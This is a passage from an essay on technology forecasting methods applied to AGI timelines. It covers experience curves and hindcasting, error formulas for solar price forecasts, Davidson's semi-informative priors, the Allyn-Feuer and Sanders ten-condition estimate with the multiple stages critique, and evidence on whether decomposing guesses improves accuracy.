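Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts for solar power prices if production growth changed. In the early 2010s, production was doubling roughly every three years, so a price decline at a rate of 0.10 a year was the same as a fall of about a quarter per doubling. If production had begun to double every two years instead, Wright's law would have implied a price fall of about 14% a year, while Moore's law would still have implied about 10%.

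### Testing the rules on past data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these rules and four others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of cost and production figures for each. They used hindcasting, which means choosing a past year, fitting the rule to the data from before it, and forecasting the costs that came later. A rule can't do well on this test just by fitting the earlier data closely.

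Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law did nearly as well because production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology. The choice of rule mattered little, since forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

Combining variables did not help much either. One of the six rules merged Moore's law with Wright's, so that cost depended on both time and production. It fitted the past well, but its errors on later years were so large and inconsistent that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They took the errors as a sign of overfitting, which happens when a flexible rule fits chance patterns in the old data that don't recur.

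*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that Wright's law is only slightly more accurate than Moore's. It also finds that the two rules usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount, so getting similar dates from both gives little extra reason to trust either.

Wright's law also had an advantage in the 2013 test because it forecast the cost at a given level of production. Using it to predict a date requires a forecast of production too. *From Sputnik to Starship*, which applies Wright's law to space launches, projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. This assumes the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average between 2010 and 2025. The starting year matters because costs began to fall faster with experience around 2010, so the modellers also tried growth rates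 from longer and shorter periods.

### Working out the error in advance

A forecaster also needs to know how far off the forecast is likely to be. The usual way to fit Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithm of past costs. This method treats every departure from the line as temporary, so an unusually high cost this year has no effect on the forecast for next year.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a random walk with drift instead:

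y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. If the forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is about

K² · (τ + τ²/m).

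The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks between now and the forecast date. The τ²/m comes from estimating the trend from limited data, since a small mistake in the yearly rate repeats every year. For a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket equals 13 with 33 years of data and 30 with five.

Farmer and Lafond checked this formula against 6,391 hindcasts covering 53 technologies and up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies. This was because shocks tended to persist, with a good year more likely to follow another good year. They added a correction for this and chose its size to match the observed errors, so they did not entirely predict the errors' overall size in advance. But they used the same correction for every technology, and it fitted well at almost every horizon.

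A shorter test had a similar result. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes researchers who fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and computed ranges for the next four years. All the later counts fell within those ranges.

### From a price to a range of dates

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Suppose a forecaster that year wanted to know when they would cost a third as much, about 27 cents. The gap formula from the previous section, applied to the trend alone, gives ln 3 / 0.10 ≈ 11 years, or 2024.

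The noise makes this date uncertain. Farmer and Lafond estimated K for solar at 0.15, so in a typical year the price deviated from its trend by more than the trend changed. With 33 years of data and the correction for persistent shocks, the logarithm of the price has a standard deviation of 0.77 after 11 years, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the 2024 price lies between 13 and 59 cents.

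To get dates, the forecaster asks how likely the price is to be below 27 cents in each year. The answer is

Φ((0.10τ − ln 3) / s(τ)),

where s(τ) is the standard deviation after τ years and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

| Year | Chance that the price is below a third of its 2013 level |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% |
| 2020 | 25% |
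| 2024 | 50% |
| 2030 | 72% |
| 2045 | 90% |

The 10% date is six years before the median, and the 90% date is 21 years after it. Lifland's distribution also stretches further toward late dates, but here the shape follows from the formula rather than from judgement. The true trend may be slower than the one estimated from 33 years of noisy data, and a slow trend delays the crossing by a long time. These figures slightly understate the chance of an early crossing, because a price can dip below 27 cents and rise again.

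Solar costs then fell faster than their trend, by around 15% a year between 2010 and 2020, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. At that rate, module prices would have fallen to a third of their 2013 level in about 2020. The model's median date would have been four years late, but the model gave a one-in-four chance of a price that low by 2020, so the outcome would not have been very surprising.

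The same work reports a much worse result for integrated assessment models, the large simulations of the economy, energy use and climate that inform climate policy. Their projections showed solar costs falling by only 2.6% a year over the same decade. At that rate, the price would not reach a third of its 2013 level until about 2055. Many of these models also included a floor below which the modellers assumed costs could not fall, and real costs repeatedly fell below it.

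We would expect this result if the relocation objection is right. Integrated assessment models are far more detailed than a line on a logarithmic graph, but the detail didn't help when modellers had built in a mistaken assumption about solar costs. The trend model did better with two measured numbers.

Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are noisier. On their fitted line, K is about 0.1 for a technology whose costs fall at a rate of 0.1 a year, and about 0.4 for one whose costs fall at 0.5 a year. Because noise grows almost in proportion to the trend, fast improvement reduces the date error caused by noise less than it reduces the error caused by a mistaken threshold. If two technologies are each expected to reach their thresholds in ten years, noise makes their dates about equally uncertain, even if one is improving five times as fast.

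### Models against experts

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) studied six energy technologies, comparing expert elicitations with four models based on Moore's law or Wright's law. In an expert elicitation, researchers question specialists and record their answers as probabilities. Meng and colleagues produced forecasts from various past years, at most ten years ahead, and checked them against the costs observed in 2019.

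The models forecast 2019 costs better than the experts did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by an Italian climate research centre that took part in the work, says the test used each method's 5th to 95th percentile range, which should contain about nine outcomes in ten. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies.

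Some of this advantage may come from the models' wider ranges, which catch more outcomes. When Meng and colleagues made forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. But width can't explain why the models' medians were closer. Stating too narrow a range is also a real mistake, and a common one. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident.

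Experts and models mostly erred in the same direction, with median forecasts above the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as widespread policies and market forces sped up progress. If so, the six technologies were not independent tests, because the same change affected most of them. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general.

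The cost of wind power also fell far faster than experts had predicted in a 2015 survey. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that when researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the new forecasts were about 50% lower than those from 2015. *Clean technology cost projections* finds that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

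Part of the reason may be social. The researcher Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar prices have already fallen that much in a decade. This pressure doesn't affect a fitted curve. But Gambhir also warned that prices might hit a floor, and solar prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon, the main raw material in solar panels, became expensive.

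Bringing every forecast forward in response would be a mistake. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, progress more than 11 years ahead was slightly slower than the trend implied, although they had less data at that distance. Forecasts made before a decade of unusually strong support for clean energy were too pessimistic, but forecasts for the next decade may not err in the same direction.

### When the record is too short for a curve

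A new technology has no long price record, so a forecaster must either ask experts for a price or find another source for the trend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that combines the two. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much engineers must customize it for each site. The forecaster then looks up how quickly costs have fallen for technologies of that type and applies Wright's law. In the paper's own test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

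The check covered only three technologies, and the inventors made it after the costs were known. Still, the result suggests that the method divides the work usefully. It asks experts to describe a design in front of them, which they seem to do better than predicting its price in ten years, and takes the rate of improvement from past cases. The method still depends on expert judgement, but of a kind that people can make reliably.

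Forecasters also have to choose which production counts as shared experience. *The structure of technological learning* examines this for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. A manufacturer might learn from every electrolyser built anywhere, or mainly from those of the same type or in the same region. Each assumption is defensible, but they lead to materially different cost projections even with the same learning rate.

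### Technologies that left a record

These tests cover technologies that survived long enough to leave data. Nagy and colleagues included every technology they could find with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which excludes products that companies abandoned after three years. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. This made sense for a study of improvement, but they judged each technology on its whole history, which a forecaster partway through would not have had.

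Nuclear electricity, one of the 13, entered commercial use in the 1950s, at about the same time as solar cells were first put to practical use, on a satellite. By 2013 the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of more than 2,000, while the cost of nuclear electricity had risen two- or threefold. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were also too low by a factor of about three. Forecasters who assume that a new technology will follow a falling cost curve are therefore assuming that its costs will behave like those of solar rather than nuclear power.

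All of these technologies also existed before their records began, so the tests measure how well people can forecast the price of a known product. Forecasting an invention is a different skill, and forecasts of inventions seem to have been worse. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthrough technologies picked by the magazine *MIT Technology Review* and judged the magazine's forecasts poor.

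### What would have to be true for AGI

Applying these results to AGI requires a measured quantity with a long record in constant units. A watt of solar capacity was the same in 1980 as in 2013. The revenue model uses dollars, which are also easy to compare, but its record is short. For a forecast six years ahead, the bracket in the error formula would be 6 + 36/3 = 18 with three years of data and about 7 with 33 years. The expected error would therefore be about 60% larger with three years of data, even if AI revenue were no noisier than the price of solar panels.

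She also has to decide what drives the trend. If progress depends on time, as under Moore's law, the trend could continue after spending levels off. If it depends on accumulated effort, as under Wright's law, progress would slow. The past trend fits a version of either rule, because AI systems have improved while time has passed and companies have spent more and more on building them. Two people who agree on every past data point can still disagree by many years about the date, because they expect different things to happen when spending growth slows.

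The error formula also has to apply. Farmer and Lafond trusted their forecast range for solar because the same formula had worked across many other technologies. The equivalent for AGI would be a set of past cases in which some measure of ability rose steadily until a new kind of technology appeared. Records of falling prices are only indirect evidence about such cases.

The error formula leaves out uncertainty about the threshold. The solar forecast had 27 years between its 10% and 90% dates, even though its threshold was an exact price. The threshold for AGI is a guess, so the range should be wider still. If someone fits a trend to AI progress and reports only the statistical error, their range will therefore be too narrow, as the energy experts' ranges were.

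## Forecasting without a known threshold: base rates and chains of conditions

Every proposed AGI threshold is a guess, so some forecasters use models that don't need one. They can look at how often people succeed at projects of this kind, or list everything that would have to happen and multiply the probabilities. Both methods are simple to follow, but they depend on judgement in places that are easy to miss.

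### Seventy years of failure

The simplest model treats each year of research as a trial that produces AGI with an unknown probability p, given that AGI hasn't arrived yet. This probability is called the hazard rate. A long run of failures suggests that p is small.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how small. He asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. His starting assumption, now known as a uniform prior, was that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If p is the yearly chance of AGI, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over all values of p gives

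∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 1).

By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1 / (n + m + 1). Dividing this by the chance of n failures gives the chance of m more failures after n have already happened. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one success in the next m years:

m / (n + m + 1).

For a single year this is 1 / (n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Historians usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 there had been 70 years without AGI. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is then 10/81, or about 12%.

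That number is hard to defend. The same formula would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial, though it shouldn't. The chance of success in the first decade falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

### A more realistic starting point

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept the repeated trials but dropped the even chance of immediate success. His report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. A forecaster who uses his model has to choose four inputs:

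- the first-trial probability, which is the chance that the first trial succeeds
- the start date, from which failures begin to count
- the definition of a trial, such as a year of research or a given increase in computing power
- the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate

Davidson usually sets the last of these to 1. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success in the next m trials after n failures is then

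m / (n + m + N − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's answer. With N at 300, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%. The table shows results for other values of N and for a later start date, 2000, by which time computing power comparable to the brain's was arguably affordable.

| First-trial probability | Years of research for a 50% chance | Next ten years, counting from 1956 | Next ten years, counting from 2000 |
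|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 12% | 27% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 7.8% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The start date matters much less further down the table, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from 70 years of failure. Under Laplace's prior, those years cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, they cut it only to 1/370.

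This weakens a popular argument for scepticism, that people have tried for decades and always failed. Davidson found that past failure alone could not justify a very low probability. A forecaster who gives one must have expected AGI to be extremely hard from the start. The forum critic in an earlier section who put the chance of AGI within ten years at well under 0.05% would need a first-trial probability below about 1 in 20,000. In 1956 he would have had to give even odds that AGI would take more than 20,000 years.

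### Which past cases resemble AGI?

The first-trial probability therefore decides most of the answer. To choose it, Davidson looked at reference classes, which are groups of past cases similar enough to serve as a guide. How often an event happens within such a group is its base rate. He used four classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he estimated a 25% chance of success within a century, which makes the first-trial probability about 1/300. A more optimistic reading gave 1/50.
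- **Transformative technologies that scientists are working on now.** If the method gave all of them a high chance, it would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs each decade. This suggested an upper limit of about 1/100.
- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** Assuming that there have been two in history, and allowing for faster technological progress in modern times, he put the upper limit at about 1/130.
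- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** About 1 in 170 unsolved conjectures is solved each year.

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considered them the least relevant, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He thought the first class seemed most relevant, but its numbers depend heavily on judgement. He called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

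The relocation objection applies here, because 1/300 is a guess, but the reference classes limit that guess. The formula shows how much the remaining disagreement matters, with the chance of AGI in the next ten years running from 0.9% to 5.6% across Davidson's whole range.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year of research in 2026 involves far more people and computers than a year in 1956, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He assumed that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole, so AI has about 2.6 times as many trials each year as a typical field. In the formula, 70 years of failure count as about 180, and the next ten years count as about 26. The chance of AGI in those ten years rises from 2.6% to about 5%.

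He also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system. Because that amount was growing even faster, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 was about 15%, compared with 8% for researcher-years and 4% for calendar years. The choice of trial can therefore almost quadruple the estimate, and forecasters cannot use data to determine which choice is right.

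Davidson's final estimate combined the three, with some weight on AGI being impossible. It gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the chance by 2036 would fall to 4.6%, which is the better figure to use today.

His conservative case for computation already looks too cautious. It assumed that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. Faster growth in computation means more trials in the coming years, but it also means that more trials have already failed.

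### What this model leaves out

Davidson deliberately excluded all evidence about how close today's systems are to AGI, so his model would give the same answer whether AI could barely recognise a cat or could already do most office work. He acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence. He also thought the model gave too high a probability of AGI in the first few years after he wrote, since the systems of the time were clearly far from AGI.

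AGI research has no clear-cut first trial, which led a reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of the model, to call the model "useless". But a forecaster can instead state the median wait, which people can debate without agreeing on what a trial is. For example, a first-trial probability of 1/300 amounts to a belief in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years.

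Assuming a constant chance is also unrealistic, because it makes 1956 the most likely year for AGI to arrive. Davidson tested an alternative in which AGI requires several independent achievements. He kept the chance of success within the first century at 25%, so adding achievements made success less likely in the early decades and more likely later. This raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, and to 6.9% with 100.

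This result depends on not knowing how many of the achievements remain. A forecaster who thinks nearly all of them are missing will get a much lower number.

### Ten things that must go right

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) took that approach in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI. Their target was much harder to meet than Davidson's. By 2043, AI had to be doing nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, on a large scale and for less than $25 an hour.

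They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the ones above it had already been met.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn jobs faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% |
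| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The 40% estimate for faster learning is based on how long people take to master a job. An AI chef that learns from each soufflé before starting the next can make a hundred no faster than a human. If AI had to learn every profession this way, it would need decades of training after its invention. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought simulation, recorded human work or many robots learning in parallel might solve this problem, but probably not in time.

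They calculated the lowest estimate, 16%, from how much computation AGI might need and what it would cost. They put the brain's computation at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour on the best chips of 2023. They expected chips to become only 10 to 100 times more cost-effective, so AGI would have to need far less computation than a brain to be cheap enough. They divided the possible requirements into ten levels, each ten times higher than the last, and gave each level a 10% chance. Nearly two thirds of the 16% comes from the lowest level, where AGI needs at most one 100,000th of a brain's computation.

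### How far the product moves

When probabilities are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result. This table shows the effect of several changes, with each probability capped at 100%.

| Change to the estimates | All ten conditions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Robots turn out to be unnecessary | 0.7% |
| Nothing derails or delays progress | 1.1% |
| The brain needs only 10¹⁵ operations a second | 1.6% |
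| Every probability is 10 points higher | 2.3% |
| Every probability is 20 points higher | 7.4% |

The 10¹⁵ figure is the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate, which Davidson also used. If the ten levels moved down to match it, the 16% would become about 65%.

No single change brings the answer near 10%, which supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's claim that their conclusion survives disagreement about any one step. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the same direction across all ten estimates. Adding ten percentage points to each multiplies the result almost sixfold, and few people could say with confidence whether a probability should be 60% or 70%.

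### The multiple stages fallacy

Critics think this method produces small mistakes in the same direction. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as an example. In 2015 Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump an even chance at each stage and put the overall chance at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

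Yudkowsky's main complaint was that when people estimate the later stages, they don't adjust enough for success in the earlier ones. A Trump who had won the first few contests would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver was assessing in 2015. Yudkowsky argued that even forecasters who know this find it hard to change their minds enough in response to a success they are only imagining.

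A simple example shows how large the error can be. Suppose AGI requires five steps and there is a 50% chance that the whole problem is easy, in which case each step has a 90% chance of success. Otherwise it is hard, and each step has a 30% chance. Any one step, considered alone, has a 60% chance. Multiplying five of these gives 8%, but the correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 30%.

Each success is evidence that the problem is easy, so the estimated chance of the next success should rise from 60% to 75% after one success and to 89% after four. A forecaster who uses 60% for every step will get an overall probability almost four times too low.

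People also avoid probabilities close to 100%, because they seem overconfident. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, points out that this caution can drive the apparent probability of almost anything towards zero. For ten steps to have an even chance of all succeeding, each needs a probability of about 93%. The estimates of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have a geometric mean of 58%.

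The list may also include unnecessary steps. For example, AGI might not need to be cheap at first if it could design cheaper chips or more efficient versions of itself. Leaving out such routes makes the product of the probabilities too low.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these objections. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low number, but said they had kept the steps general enough to cover different routes and had estimated each one assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. They expected companies in a world on the way to AGI to build chip factories and power stations much faster than they do today. But they also expected more regulation and a greater risk of war in that world, which lowered some of their estimates. They doubted that AI could speed up hardware progress much, because the energy efficiency of chips is approaching physical limits.

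It is therefore unfair to say that they simply multiplied unconditional probabilities. The formula is correct, and much of the dispute is about whether their numbers are too low. But at least one step seems insufficiently conditioned on the earlier ones. The top three levels in their cost calculation would tie up a million or more chips for a single AGI, even if chips were 100 times better than in 2023. Researchers could hardly have developed and tested algorithms that need so many chips, yet the first step assumes that they have working algorithms. Removing those levels raises the 16% to about 22% and the final answer to just under 0.6%, so correcting this mistake alone would not change the conclusion.

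Listing many routes to AGI can make it seem too likely as easily as listing many obstacles can make it seem too unlikely. Someone who lists ten independent routes and gives each a 20% chance will conclude that there is an 89% chance that at least one will work.

### Three years of evidence

Some of the conditions look more likely now than they did in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supported their 60% estimate for algorithms partly by citing the slow progress of driverless cars, which had not yet affected taxi drivers' jobs. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities. This is only a mild surprise given their forecast, since they had said commercial success was possible this decade.

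Evidence on cost is more important. They estimate that matching one brain would take at least 100,000 of the best chips of 2023. Companies now run many simultaneous copies of systems that can complete programming tasks lasting hours, which would be impossible if each copy needed that many chips. So at least some skilled work needs far less computation than they estimated for the brain. But programming may be unusually easy to automate, and they were forecasting the automation of nearly every job.

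Chip production has grown quickly too. They based their estimate of output at the time on Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was about $4 billion a quarter. Nvidia reported $89 billion for the three months to July 2026. Some of this 22-fold rise reflects more expensive chips, so output has grown by less. They had also assumed rapid growth in a world heading for AGI, so the increase may only confirm that we could be in such a world.

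The other five conditions are harder to check. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after safety incidents, but a short pause is very different from a delay beyond 2043. AI development has otherwise continued, but that is little evidence either way. If the five risks were spread evenly over 20 years, the paper's own estimates would imply about an 86% chance of getting through the first three years without a derailment.

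### Using the two models as checks

The hazard model is most useful when nobody can measure how much of the work is finished. Davidson notes that it would be pointless to use it to predict when transistor counts will pass a given number, which can be extrapolated from a trend, or when a phone will be released if its maker has already announced the date. For AGI, it gives a starting point that doesn't depend on excitement about the latest systems.

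Suppose a forecaster's unaided estimate is a 50% chance of AGI within ten years. To get there from 2.6%, she needs evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AGI is coming in that time as if it isn't. From the 5% for researcher-years, the ratio is about 19. Recent progress in AI may be evidence that strong, but she now has to argue that it is. The base rate leaves out that evidence, so it can't show whether her estimate is right.

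The chain of conditions is a better check on estimates that leave out practical obstacles. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all human work by 2043 should have an opinion about robots and chip factories, and listing the conditions makes her state it. The method works best when the steps are few and all necessary. She should also compare the product of the steps' probabilities with her direct estimate of the same outcome. Multiplying Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's first three probabilities gives a 3.8% chance that AI able to learn human jobs quickly will cost less than $25 an hour to run by 2043. If her direct estimate is 30%, she has to find a step whose probability she thinks is too low or admit that her estimate overlooked a difficulty.

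## Does breaking a guess into parts improve it?

A direct estimate and one built from parts can correct each other only if the parts contain information the forecaster hadn't already taken into account. People who raise the relocation objection doubt that the parts contain such information.

### The objection at its strongest

A date calculated from intuitive inputs deserves no more trust than those inputs, because the calculation doesn't make them more likely to be right. The AI 2027 forecasters, for example, guessed that human researchers would need 2 to 15 years to get from an AI that could do all of a company's coding to one that could do all of its research. A critic in an online forum asked why the range shouldn't be 2 to 15 months, or 20 to 150 years, and argued that other people's intuitions could move the date of AGI from 2027 to 2047 or even 2177.

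A forecaster can also unintentionally choose inputs that produce the date she already had in mind. In the gap formula, a quantity that grows by half an order of magnitude a year reaches a threshold 1,000 times today's level in six years, and one 10 billion times today's level in twenty. If nobody knows the threshold, she can justify either date. She will probably recheck her numbers if the answer looks absurd and stop once it looks reasonable, which pulls the model towards her original guess.

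Few people have the time or training to dispute a simulation, whereas anyone can dispute a guess like "AGI by 2032". dynomight thinks formal forecasts are hard to dispute because the mathematics obscures what the made-up numbers mean.

*Facts vs. Fears*, by the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), made the same complaint about fault trees, the diagrams that engineers use to break a possible accident into chains of smaller failures. Someone relying on "educated intuition" has to decide which branches to draw and how much each one matters, even though the diagrams look objective. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a multi-million-dollar fault-tree study of the chance of a reactor core melting. A committee that reviewed it three years later was certain that its error ranges were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

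A calculation adds no evidence about the world, so much of the objection is correct. But people don't know everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone who knows the price of each item in her shopping basket can still be surprised by the total. Similarly, a forecaster may change her mind when she sees what her intuitions imply, even if she has learned no new facts about AI.

### A website that asked for the parts

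*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a website built on this idea. Most of its makers worked at or were visiting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI. Users drew separate probability distributions for how long Moore's law would last, how much computation it would take to model a brain, and how likely a nuclear war or other major disruption was. They also considered whether new technology might produce more intelligent scientists and so speed up research. The program combined their answers into a distribution over dates for human-level AI, so users never entered a date themselves. It did this by running each possible future forward until AI arrived, a catastrophe struck or the year 2070 came.

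The makers wanted to discourage people from relying on a single story about the future, because a story made of several likely parts can still be unlikely as a whole. Rayhawk and colleagues report that for many users, the main scenario had less than half of their total probability.

The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* argues that two ways of reaching an answer are better than one. If a user's overall impression differs wildly from the result of her separate answers, at least one of them is wrong, and she has a reason to look for the mistake. It also says that dividing the question should make arguments more productive. Two people who say 2030 and 2080 may have little to discuss until they discover that they agree about computer chips and disagree only about the brain. A user who knew nothing about nuclear war could adopt the experts' figures shown beside that question and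 save her own judgement for subjects she understood.

The makers didn't claim that the built-up date would always be better. The program would help if a user had combined the pieces badly in her head. But her overall impression might also draw on information that she hadn't used for any of the pieces. For example, if she has watched years of research projects finish late, that experience might affect the date she would name without affecting any of her separate answers. The makers said it isn't obvious which estimate to prefer in such cases.

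They also warned users about the default answers on the site. People who start from a number they have just seen usually adjust it too little, so a user who changed only a few defaults might get a date that reflected the makers' intuitions more than her own. They advised users to clear their minds and take the questionnaire again later, because averaging guesses made at different times can improve accuracy.

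The model's most serious simplification was to treat a user's errors on different questions as independent. Its makers gave an example of related errors. If engineers can copy a brain only by reproducing every neuron, they will need both more computing power and better brain scans than if a rough copy is enough, so someone who misjudges the level of detail required will be wrong about both. A user who is too optimistic about technology in general will also be too optimistic in most of her answers.

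### How the errors combine

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate how much computation AGI would need, and her unaided guess is typically off by a factor of 10 in either direction. She then breaks the estimate into four parts that multiply together, and is typically off by a factor of 2 on each.

Errors that multiply become errors that add once they are written as logarithms. If the logarithm of each part's error has standard deviation s, and the errors of any two parts have correlation ρ, the standard deviation for n parts together is

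s · √(n · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

If each part is typically off by a factor of 2, s is 0.30. With four parts whose errors are uncorrelated, the combined error is 0.60, or a factor of 4, which is much better than the guess. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the combined error is 1.11, or a factor of about 13.

| Correlation between the parts' errors | Typical error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|
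| 0 | Factor of 4 |
| 0.2 | Factor of 5.8 |
| 0.4 | Factor of 7.8 |
| 0.6 | Factor of 10 |
| 0.8 | Factor of 13 |
| 1 | Factor of 16 |

In this example, breaking up the guess improves it if the correlation between the errors is below about 0.6 and makes it worse if the correlation is higher. The parts must also be much easier to estimate than the whole. If she is off by a factor of 3 on each, the combined error is a factor of 9 even when the errors are independent, which is hardly a gain.

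Ignoring the correlation also makes a forecaster too confident. If she assumes the errors are independent, her 90% range will extend about a factor of 10 either side of her estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the range should extend a factor of 67 either way, and the truth will fall outside her range about 37% of the time instead of 10%.

Engineers have missed hidden connections like this. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The systems were meant to be independent, but their control cables ran too close together. Ordinary forecasters seem to have trouble with connections too. *The Sum and Its Parts*, a study of how people forecast sales, finds that they tend to ignore how demand at different shops moves together.

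If the quantity is a threshold in the gap formula, a better estimate of it improves the date less when progress is fast. Cutting the error in the threshold from a factor of 10 to a factor of 4 reduces the error in the date by less than a year if progress is 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and by about four years if it is 0.1.

### Film, tobacco and postcards

Psychologists have tested decomposition on questions whose answers they could look up. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave up to five such questions to 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania's business school. One was how many pounds of tobacco the United States had produced in 1969 (1.8 billion). Half of the students answered directly. The other half estimated quantities such as the population, the share of people who smoked cigarettes, pipes or cigars,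 how much each smoker smoked a day, and how many cigarettes there were in a pound of tobacco. The researchers then calculated an answer from those estimates.

The students worked in three groups, which gave 13 comparisons between the two methods. Estimating in parts was significantly more accurate in nine comparisons and less accurate in one. Of the students who answered the tobacco question directly, 64% were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those who estimated in parts.

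Breaking a guess into parts helped most where people knew least. Students could already guess the number of American families to within a factor of about 1.3, and working in parts barely helped. The hardest question was about a Philadelphia radio contest in which teenagers sent in handwritten postcards advertising chewing gum. Working in parts cut the typical error in one group from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which is still too large for the estimate to be useful for most purposes.

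The students had also received breakdowns that someone else had prepared. In a small follow-up, 11 students broke down two of the problems themselves. They did worse on both than 11 others who received a ready-made breakdown, although the differences were not statistically significant. Anyone modelling AGI has to design the breakdown as well as fill it in.

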